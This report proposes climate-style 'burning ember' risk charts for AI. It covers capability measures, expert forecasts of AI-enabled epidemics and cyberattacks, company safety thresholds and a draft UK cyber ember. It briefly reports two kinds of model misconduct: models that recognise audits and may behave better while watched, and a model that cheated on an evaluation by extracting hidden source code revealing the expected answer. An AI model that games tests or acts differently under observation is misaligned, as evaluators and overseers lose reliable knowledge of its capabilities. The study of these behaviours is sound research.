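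By May 2026, the tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the most capable models reliably. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and METR called any result above that unreliable. The human completion times are also a weak point. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which had human times of at least eight hours, but only five of those times came from timing people.

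METR released harder tasks in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. On an axis marked evenly in hours, almost every model from before 2026 would sit at the bottom, so the chart would need a logarithmic axis, on which each doubling takes up the same space. Changing the scale would stretch some risk transitions and squeeze others, without any change in the evidence.

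The trend covers tasks that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, compares estimates based on METR's data with internal figures from two companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The METR-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some gap is unsurprising, because real work is messier and depends on knowledge that a newcomer lacks. But with a gap this large, an ember team could not assume that a system with a one-week horizon could run a one-week criminal operation.

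### Tests in one domain

A test can also measure the dangerous skill itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one design for biological weapons, in which novices work through a simulation of the key steps with or without an AI model. The result is

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 10% of novices succeeded alone and 30% with the model, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. Uplift is much closer to a measure of harm than an exam score is, because it measures what the model adds to what people could already do. But measuring uplift is slow and expensive, and the test has to use a safe substitute for the real task.

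Tests of a specific domain can show differences that a general index hides. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot says it reduced the hacking skills of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. A general index that combines dozens of benchmarks might barely change as a result.

A developer can therefore lower one dangerous capability on purpose, but filtering is unlikely to remove it entirely. A generally capable model will probably still have much of the hacking skill, because finding a flaw in software takes the same understanding of code as fixing one.

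### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the climate, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being measured. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report that accompanies the model, describes more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. If such a model deliberately did worse, evaluators would place it too low on the capability axis.

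Anthropic used automated audits to score four recent models on misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against the developer's intentions. Lower scores are better, and they fell as the models got bigger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan takes this as preliminary evidence that stronger pretraining makes models easier to align. But Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for recognising tests, so it may have behaved better because it knew it was being audited. If Kaplan is right, some risks could fall as capability rises, a possibility that climate embers do not have to allow for.

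Errors also occur in the other direction. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such cases. Counting them as successes overstates the model's skill at the intended task, but counting them as failures ignores a skill that matters a good deal for cybersecurity.

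All this makes upper limits on a model's capability especially hard to establish. AI companies often justify releasing a model by showing that it cannot do something dangerous. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that few tests are still hard enough to show this. A test that every model passes can show that a model is above some point on the capability axis, but it can't set an upper limit.

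### Whose capability?

The world has one global mean temperature at any moment, but the most capable existing AI model is usually not one that the public can use. The table shows Anthropic's own figures, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 (released) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 (released) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
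| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, which is a larger gap than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months on its index of cyber skills, on which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards.

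Which model belongs on the axis depends on the harm. For the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research, or act against their developers' wishes inside a company, it is the best internal model. For misuse by ordinary customers, it is the best public model with its safeguards in place. For criminals who want no company watching them, it is the best open-weight model. A single chart could mark all three on the same axis, much as the IPCC drew a line across its embers at the warming of 2011–2020. The distance between the marks would also be useful. If a closed model reached the red part of the cyber bar today and the lag between closed and open-weight models held, defenders would have about half a year before anyone could download something similar.

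The internal mark would be the hardest to place. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check them as they can check a temperature record. Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to admitting outside evaluators who can test unreleased models.

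### Tools, cost and speed

A model's score also depends on its tools and budget. METR connects each model to software that lets it run commands and work in steps, and tries out different versions of that software before the main test. An axis that showed only models would miss improvements from better tools, including tools built long after a model's release.

The cost of each attempt affects risk because an attacker can keep trying. If an attempt costs $10 and works 1% of the time, a success costs $1,000 on average. If the price per attempt falls to 10 cents, a success costs $10. Many more people could then afford to attack, and the risk would rise even though the model's capability, and so its position on the axis, had not changed.

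Leaving out speed matters more in an AI chart than in a climate one. The planet warms by roughly 0.2°C a decade, so a risk transition half a degree wide takes about 25 years to cross. At 14 index points a year, AI would cross a transition 14 points wide in one year, which is how long software companies, hospitals and governments would have to adjust. If an expert panel took a year to agree on the colours, frontier models might move from yellow to red before the chart was published.

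Climate scientists face a milder version of these problems, and they sometimes respond by replacing temperature on the axis with a more direct cause of the damage. The ocean report scored the risk to coasts against centimetres of sea-level rise, because sea level affects flooding more directly than air temperature does. Carbon dioxide makes the sea more acidic whether or not the air warms, so its concentration is a better axis than temperature for harm from acidification.

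### One axis or several

The best argument for a single AI index is that capabilities tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks from different subject areas. An index also lets readers compare one bar with another, and it is harder to manipulate than loss, since a company that wanted a lower score would have to make its product worse or lie.

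The correlations probably overstate how well an index would work for the best models, because they come from models of very different strengths, and a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything. The order of the best models is less consistent across fields. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 on the overall index but trails it in software engineering, by 164 to 167, and GPT-6 Astra's own score in mathematics is 170. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its staff's real work, and that none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

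Global temperature is a good axis even though regional climates differ, because regional warming follows the global mean fairly predictably. No government can decide to warm the world while keeping the Arctic cold. AI developers, however, can train a model heavily in one skill, as they have done with coding, or filter another out, as Moonshot did. The more they do so, the less one can infer from a general score about any particular danger.

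A separate axis for each risk is therefore better wherever a good test exists. The bar for biological weapons could use uplift to novices, and the bar for AI research could use the share of that research done by AI, which is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The general index could be a second scale beside each bar, showing roughly where the frontier stood when a model first reached each level on the domain test. This scale would need regular correction, because a filtered model and an unfiltered one with the same general score could be at quite different heights on the bar.

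## Expert estimates and existing charts of AI risk

After choosing an axis, someone has to judge how dangerous each point on it would be. Nobody seems to have published a true burning-ember diagram for AI, with a separate bar for each kind of harm, a capability scale and a confidence level for each risk transition. But researchers and companies have drawn simpler charts, and since 2025 several groups have asked experts to estimate the risk at different levels of capability.

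### Charts and zones

*AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) presents a "simplified landscape" of future AI systems, with capability on the vertical axis and "Property X" on the horizontal axis. Property X is a cluster of traits that includes acting like an agent, planning far ahead and understanding how to gain influence. Systems high on both axes are in the danger zone, unless researchers have solved the alignment problem and can reliably make a system pursue the goals people intend.

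The four authors compare this to electricity. Generating a lot of power endangers the climate only if much of it comes from high-carbon sources, so a country can either use less power or switch to cleaner sources. Similarly, they hope to steer developers towards systems that are very capable but low in Property X. An ember drawn against capability alone would hide that option, because it would put a very capable protein-folding program at the same height as an equally capable system that makes its own plans.

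They drew the boundary and rated existing systems by their own judgement. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, got "none/low", ChatGPT "low/medium", and GATO, a DeepMind system that could do many kinds of task, "high". They expected other experts to give similar ratings but didn't test this, and they acknowledged that nobody had a way to measure Property X. The ratings also became dated quickly. ChatGPT got its score partly because it had no agency, but chatbot companies now sell agents that do days of work.

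In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a framework with green, yellow and red zones. The zones look more like a burning-ember diagram, but each colour stands for what a developer should do rather than a level of risk. Green means deploying the model as usual, yellow means adding stronger safeguards, and red means stopping.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses a similar idea to the two-axis chart as an equation:

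gap = capability of AI − capacity to control it

The paper offers this only as notation, because the two quantities have no common scale. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of hacking tasks and 70% of companies repair serious software flaws within a month. Subtracting gives a gap of 0.1. If only 30% of companies repair them within a week, using a week as the standard raises the gap to 0.5, even though the model and the companies are the same.

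### Company thresholds as boundaries

The boundaries with the most practical effect are in AI companies' safety frameworks. Each one is a level of capability in a dangerous field, such as hacking or biology, at which the company promises extra safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its boundaries Critical Capability Levels. According to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company also sets an "alert threshold", a point at which a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

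Companies usually define these levels in words. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes OpenAI's 2023 framework, which rated a model a "high" cybersecurity risk if, for example, it could find valuable flaws in well-defended targets and show how to exploit them, all without human help. Anthropic's policy at the time distinguished "yellow line" from "red line" capabilities. Companies revise these documents often, so the current rules may differ.

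*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines a capability threshold as the level at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. It predicts that the thresholds will change as society adapts. A threshold therefore contains an assumption about defences, as an ember does, but companies seldom state that assumption as precisely as the land report does.

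Each company also sets the threshold at which its own products count as dangerous, and it has an incentive to set that threshold high. The December 2025 review gave no credit to the framework that uses Critical Capability Levels for having staff whose job is to challenge management on risk, because the framework mentions none. The review also recommended tracking signs of risk other than capability.

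Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that triggering safeguards when a threshold is crossed leaves risk unmeasured, because nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient. Most of the expert surveys since 2025 are attempts to estimate the missing numbers.

### The chance of an epidemic

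In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how these estimates would change if AI models had various capabilities. The table gives the experts' median estimates, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

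| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on the sale of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards would stop users from tricking models into ignoring their rules. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to check their customers and orders. The experts judged that the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The last two rows are like a pair of embers, one for weak defences and one for strong defences.

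Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, before the study came out. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore implied a risk of 1.5%.

Later forecasters gave a lower estimate. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people that began after August 2025. Their median for 2028 was 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. These were different people from the earlier forecasters, and some may not have known about o3's result. But the gap suggests that a test score can seem more alarming when people imagine it than after a model achieves it. An ember team that relied on conditional forecasts would have to ask forecasters again after each condition came true.

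### Checking the forecasters against a trial

The later survey was mainly meant to test whether forecasters could predict the results of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks related to making a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

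| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, but the groups were too small to conclude firmly who forecasts better. Together with the earlier survey, these results show that forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

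Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk of an outbreak in 2028 if a repeat of the trial with newer models gave different results. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The estimates rise almost in a straight line, by about 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of success, so these forecasters did not expect a sudden jump in risk at any one success rate.

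Three points are enough to place a risk transition once someone defines the colours. Suppose a panel counts an annual risk up to 0.5% as moderate and above 1% as high. Linear interpolation between the three points gives an annual risk of 0.5% when 15% of novices succeed and 1% when about 38% do. The bar would change from yellow to red between those two success rates.

The range uses medians, so it does not show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or more, so under this rule they would colour the bar red at the bottom. Another quarter put it at 0.005% or less. The spread narrowed considerably in a follow-up survey, after the forecasters had seen the trial results and each other's answers. The trial results gave them a good reason to agree more, but they may also have wanted to avoid standing out, and the survey cannot separate the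 two effects.

### Turning a threshold into expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked in the other direction, starting with a capability threshold and calculating the consequences of crossing it. The threshold is crossed when AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. He considered only individuals and very small groups.

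His model estimates how many people could make and release a virus, what fraction would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people would die. Past the threshold, the number of capable people rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because he assumes that the newly capable people are much less likely to try than specialists with doctorates.

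The change adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion. That meets the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's 2025 framework. The estimate is useful because it connects a boundary on a company's chart to a stated amount of damage, and critics can dispute each step.

His 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02–1.4% for the lower risk and 0.15–13% for the higher risk. The top of the first range is above the central estimate for the second. Eleven reviewers (six experts and five superforecasters) gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. They agreed with him reasonably well on the size of the increase, but they had his report and model when they made their estimates.

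### From hacking tests to damage

Research on cyberattacks has come closer to using a capability scale with several levels. The nonprofit SaferAI began with a small pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had solved these tasks in times ranging from 7 to 330 minutes. For each task, experts were asked to assume that it was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve, and to estimate the chance that a criminal group with that model could create working malware. Without AI, the chance was 25%.

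The experts' estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve every task. They worked in two groups, which came to disagree. For a task that had taken people about four hours, the three remaining members of one group gave 55–60%, and the two in the other both gave 33%. The first group thought a model that could solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the second thought real malware was much messier than a puzzle.

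The pilot accidentally tested whether two panels with the same evidence would agree, though it had far too few people to settle the question. Discussion brought members' views closer together within each panel, but the two panels still disagreed widely. Consensus within one panel is therefore weak evidence that another panel would agree.

SaferAI's later study models nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing emails to espionage by governments. For each one, the expected loss is

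annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 criminal groups each made 10 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, the expected annual loss would be $50 million. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, the expected loss would more than double, to about $104 million.

Nine human experts made estimates for one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. They worked alone, met to discuss their reasons and then revised their numbers. Each expert made about 50 estimates, covering ten risk factors at five levels of difficulty. Because this process takes weeks, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five imaginary experts to make the estimates for the other eight attacks.

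The human experts estimated that risk would rise steadily with the difficulty of the tasks AI could solve, as a burning-ember diagram requires. But they disagreed more as the tasks got harder, at least about quantities such as the number of attackers. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the humans but quantities up to 70% lower, and their estimate of the total increase in risk could be less than a tenth of the humans' estimate. Their curve was also jagged, with lower risk for some harder tasks than for easier ones.

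AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two. The decrease arose partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Part of it is also an artefact, because the original estimates had a long upper tail, which pulls up the average, and the simulated experts often replaced it with a narrower and more even range. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

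*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, examines a single, much larger danger, self-spreading programs that destroy data. A small group of experts and forecasters estimated the probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the rare kind of exploit that such a worm needs. They disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

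### Slow and rapid progress

The broadest estimates come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its members as 339 carefully chosen experts. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median estimates for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

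| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100. By 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

These scenarios combine capability with speed. AI in the slow world may reach the same level as in the rapid world, only later. Forecasters said faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, so even a perfect capability scale would not capture the part of the added risk that comes from speed. Because the survey has only two scenarios, it also can't show where between them the risk rises.

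### A ranking of 24 risks

The largest survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has no capability axis. It reports three rounds of questions to 272 experts in 37 countries, beginning in September 2025. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be over five years. The worst category, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or a comparable loss of something intangible such as democracy.

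MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's web page, reports as its main result that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments add no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the chance fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers. Again, each pair of estimates resembles two embers with different levels of adaptation, except that each ember shows the risk at only one temperature.

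Even the ranking is somewhat unclear. The top three risks share a mean severity of 3.49 on a five-point scale, and the next two score 3.47 and 3.44. When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was twentieth by severity. The severity scale also had no category for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

The table summarises what each study could contribute to an ember.

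| Study | What varies | What an ember could use |
|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues | Novices' success with AI, at three levels | A rough risk transition for epidemics |
| Murray and colleagues, human panel | Hardest hacking task AI can solve, at five levels per test | A rough risk transition for one kind of ransomware |
| Murray and colleagues, pilot | Hardest hacking task AI can solve, at five levels | A curve for one step of an attack |
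| Williams and colleagues | Thirteen separate AI capabilities | The rise in risk after each one |
| Righetti | Below or above a threshold | The rise in risk at that threshold |
| GovAI | Whether one capability is widely available | The rise in risk after it appears |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Slow or rapid progress | A comparison of two futures |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Safeguards only | A ranking, to help choose the bars |

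### Comparison with the climate panels

Most of these panels were larger than the one behind the IPCC land report's embers, but they had much less evidence. Participants in SaferAI's pilot had only a description of each hacking task, with no table of published impacts to consult. They had seven and a half minutes to read each description and make a first estimate.

The experts who volunteered for these studies may have been more worried than their colleagues, as in the 2005–2006 survey of climate tipping points. The 272-expert survey let people nominate themselves. Its organisers also invited 826 people through their database and colleagues' suggestions, and 20% of them completed the survey. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its later study, and nine accepted.

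Comparing two panels suggests that estimates depend heavily on who is asked and what they are asked. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The 272-expert panel gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks alone, with a much higher threshold for deaths. The 21% is a mean, which a few very worried experts can pull up, and it includes intangible harms. Even so, the two panels would probably colour the same bar differently.

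The estimates also vary more than in most burning-ember assessments. Among the epidemic forecasters, the upper quartile was 200 times the lower quartile, which is closer to the very wide ranges in the tipping-point survey.

The AI researchers are ahead of the land team in one respect, because Parry and colleagues checked their forecasters against a known result. An ember team could do the same and give more weight to the people who predicted the result well. In the Parry survey, the 15 most accurate forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole group, so the weighting would have moved the bar only slightly.

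### Invented precision

The obvious objection to all these figures is that they make guesses look like measurements. Multiplying estimates together also multiplies their errors. If each of the four factors in SaferAI's formula is double its true value, the expected loss is sixteen times too high. The 272-expert survey describes its figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. People also tend to repeat published numbers without their ranges, as happened with the tipping-point survey's "one in six chance".

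A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubted that detailed risk models are worth the effort, guessing that experts who knew everything a new AI model could do would give better estimates if asked directly for the annual risk. That may be true, and researchers could test it by having one group estimate the steps and another the total for something they can soon check, such as next year's reported losses from cybercrime. But a single total gives critics no reasoning to examine. When the two groups in SaferAI's pilot disagreed, their reasons showed that researchers should investigate whether success on puzzles predicts success with real malware.

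The main reply to the objection is that companies and governments already act on judgements about risk, usually without stating them. A company that releases a model has decided that the danger is acceptable. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) criticise current safety tests for relying on unstated assumptions. They propose adapting probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent in the Apollo programme and which engineers now use for nuclear power stations. Engineers trace each sequence of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how likely each step is, and combine the estimates.

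The method is hard to apply to AI. Engineers know roughly how often a pump or valve fails, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to choose a broad probability band, such as a power of ten, instead of an exact probability. Assessors also record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

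This answers the complaint about secrecy better than the complaint about accuracy, since writing down a bad guess does not make it more accurate. Broad bands remove most of the false precision, and they suit an ember, which has only four colours. They may still be too narrow for some AI risks. Righetti's 90% range for the chance of an epidemic past his threshold is 0.15–13%, which overlaps three tenfold ranges (0.1–1%, 1–10% and 10–100%). On an ember, his estimate would justify a long blur between colours and a low confidence rating.

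## Drafting an ember for AI-enabled cyberattack

Cyberattack may be the easiest AI risk to draw as an ember, because governments already record incidents and researchers regularly test how well models can hack. The example below is for the United Kingdom and, like the land report, sets out the harm, the axis and the criteria before the colours. All of its placements are illustrative, because no expert panel has agreed to them.

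### The harm, the axis and the criteria

This ember covers damage to UK organisations from people who use AI to break into computer systems. The damage includes stolen data, lost money and interrupted services. The ember excludes attacks that AI systems carry out without anyone asking them to, and outages that defenders cause while repairing their own systems. The climate embers similarly exclude harm from responses to climate change.

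The axis can be a rough scale of difficulty built from two sets of tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body. The first is a set of hacking tasks, which AISI uses to estimate time horizons like METR's, but at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes and gave a February 2026 estimate that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tasks were no longer hard enough to measure its horizon. The second set, simulated company networks that AISI calls cyber ranges, is harder.

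| Rung | What a model can do without human help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually complete hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 2 | Take over a small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 3 | Take over a better-secured network with no planted weakness | GPT-6 Astra |
| 4 | Do the same while a security team fights back | None so far, because these ranges have no defenders |

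The rungs are in order, but the spacing between them is arbitrary. The step from 2 to 3 may be much larger than the step from 3 to 4, so the length of a colour on this bar has no meaning.

For criminals, the relevant model is the best open-weight one. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* cites AISI reporting that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. That lag probably put open-weight models between rungs 2 and 3 in early December 2026.

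The criteria can borrow from the incident severity scale of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK agency that helps organisations under attack. A "highly significant" incident seriously affects central government, essential services, the economy or a large part of the population, and a "national emergency" is one grade worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* reports 18 highly significant incidents and no national emergencies in the agency's 2025 review.

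| Level | Criterion, for the UK over one year |
|---|---|
| Undetectable | Investigators cannot attribute any harm to attackers' use of AI with medium confidence |
| Moderate | They can, but AI adds fewer than 18 highly significant incidents |
| High | AI adds 18 or more |
| Very high | AI adds at least one national emergency, and good security practice no longer stops most attacks |

Risk becomes high when AI alone would double the 2025 figure. Another panel might choose a threshold of 10 or 50, which would shift the colours on the ember.

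The first set of placements assumes weak defences. Organisations carry on as they are, and many leave known flaws unrepaired for weeks. This corresponds to the low-to-no adaptation in the climate embers.

### From undetectable to moderate

Detecting an increase in harm and attributing it to AI are separate tests. The best incident count comes from Japan, but the evidence about cause there is poor.

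Japanese companies must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that companies disclosed fewer than 200 leaks a month from April to June 2026, but 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives totals of 303 for September and 1,256 for the previous fiscal year. October's rate was about 52 a day, compared with 10 a day in September and 3.4 a day in the previous fiscal year.

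Chance can't plausibly explain a jump of that size. Companies are also unlikely to have suddenly become more willing to report, since reporting was mandatory. But the figures count reports, and one break-in at a cloud provider can force many of its customers to file reports. If each attack produced an average of five reports in October but only one in September, the number of attacks hardly changed. Some of the leaks may also have happened months before anyone noticed them.

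On cause, the Nippon.com staff write only that many of the breaches are "thought" to involve AI, and they give no number. Climate scientists attribute heatwaves by comparing how often they occur with and without warming. The equivalent for attacks is

share due to AI = 1 − (attacks without AI / attacks with AI)

The share would be 1 − 10/52, or about 80%, if September's rate represented a world without AI and every report were a separate attack. Neither assumption is reliable. Criminals were already using AI in September, and something else may have changed in October, such as the discovery of a flaw in a popular program.

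The British evidence links attacks to AI much more clearly, but its numbers are weaker. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that on 24 November three NCSC officials described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model carry out an attack step by step. The effects ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems.

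The officials gave no count, and they were describing only attacks that used AI. If existing attackers start using AI, there will be a marked rise in such attacks even if the total number of cyberattacks stays the same.

Three weeks before the officials' statement, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found software flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two statements are compatible, since attacks may have risen while remaining few compared with the number of new flaws, or the agency may have needed time to investigate the autumn's incidents.

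On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns worldwide since at least October, against targets including governments and police forces. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA, the US cyber defence agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither statement gives a number of attacks. But the FBI also published identifying traces of one tool, ARTEX, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Investigators could use these traces to recognise the tool and eventually count its victims.

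Finding ARTEX on a victim's network would prove that the attacker used AI, but not that the attack depended on it. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC officials wrote that the weaknesses were already known and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not get elsewhere. They said the tools' advantages were speed, thoroughness and low cost. If so, AI's main effect is to increase the number of attacks, and measuring that increase would require counting all attacks, whether or not they used AI.

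One incident comes closer to showing what AI contributed. Johnson reports that an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference about an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and gave the model a very simple instruction, and the model broke in within 90 minutes. The simplicity of the instruction may mean the attacker could not have done the work alone, although a skilled attacker in a hurry might have typed the same thing.

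On this evidence, the bar turns from white to yellow between rungs 1 and 2, with medium confidence. Open-weight models would have been near rung 2 in September, because Mythos Preview had reached it in April. The transition begins below rung 2 because the CrowdStrike analyst said older open models worked well enough for many groups.

Medium confidence is reasonable for the colour but too high for the position. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports that ARTEX came out in July and attackers were misusing it within weeks. The autumn rise may therefore have followed the release of a tool, with no change in the models, and a ladder of model skills does not account for tool releases.

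### From moderate to high

For the next transition, detection matters less than how much AI changes the outcome of an attack. Testing different models on the same simulated network is a roughly controlled comparison. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, while GPT-6 Astra did in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra did in all 12.

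The difference between the models is far too large to be luck, though succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs does not mean a model will always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time. All 12 runs also used the same network, so they are weak evidence of how success would vary across others.

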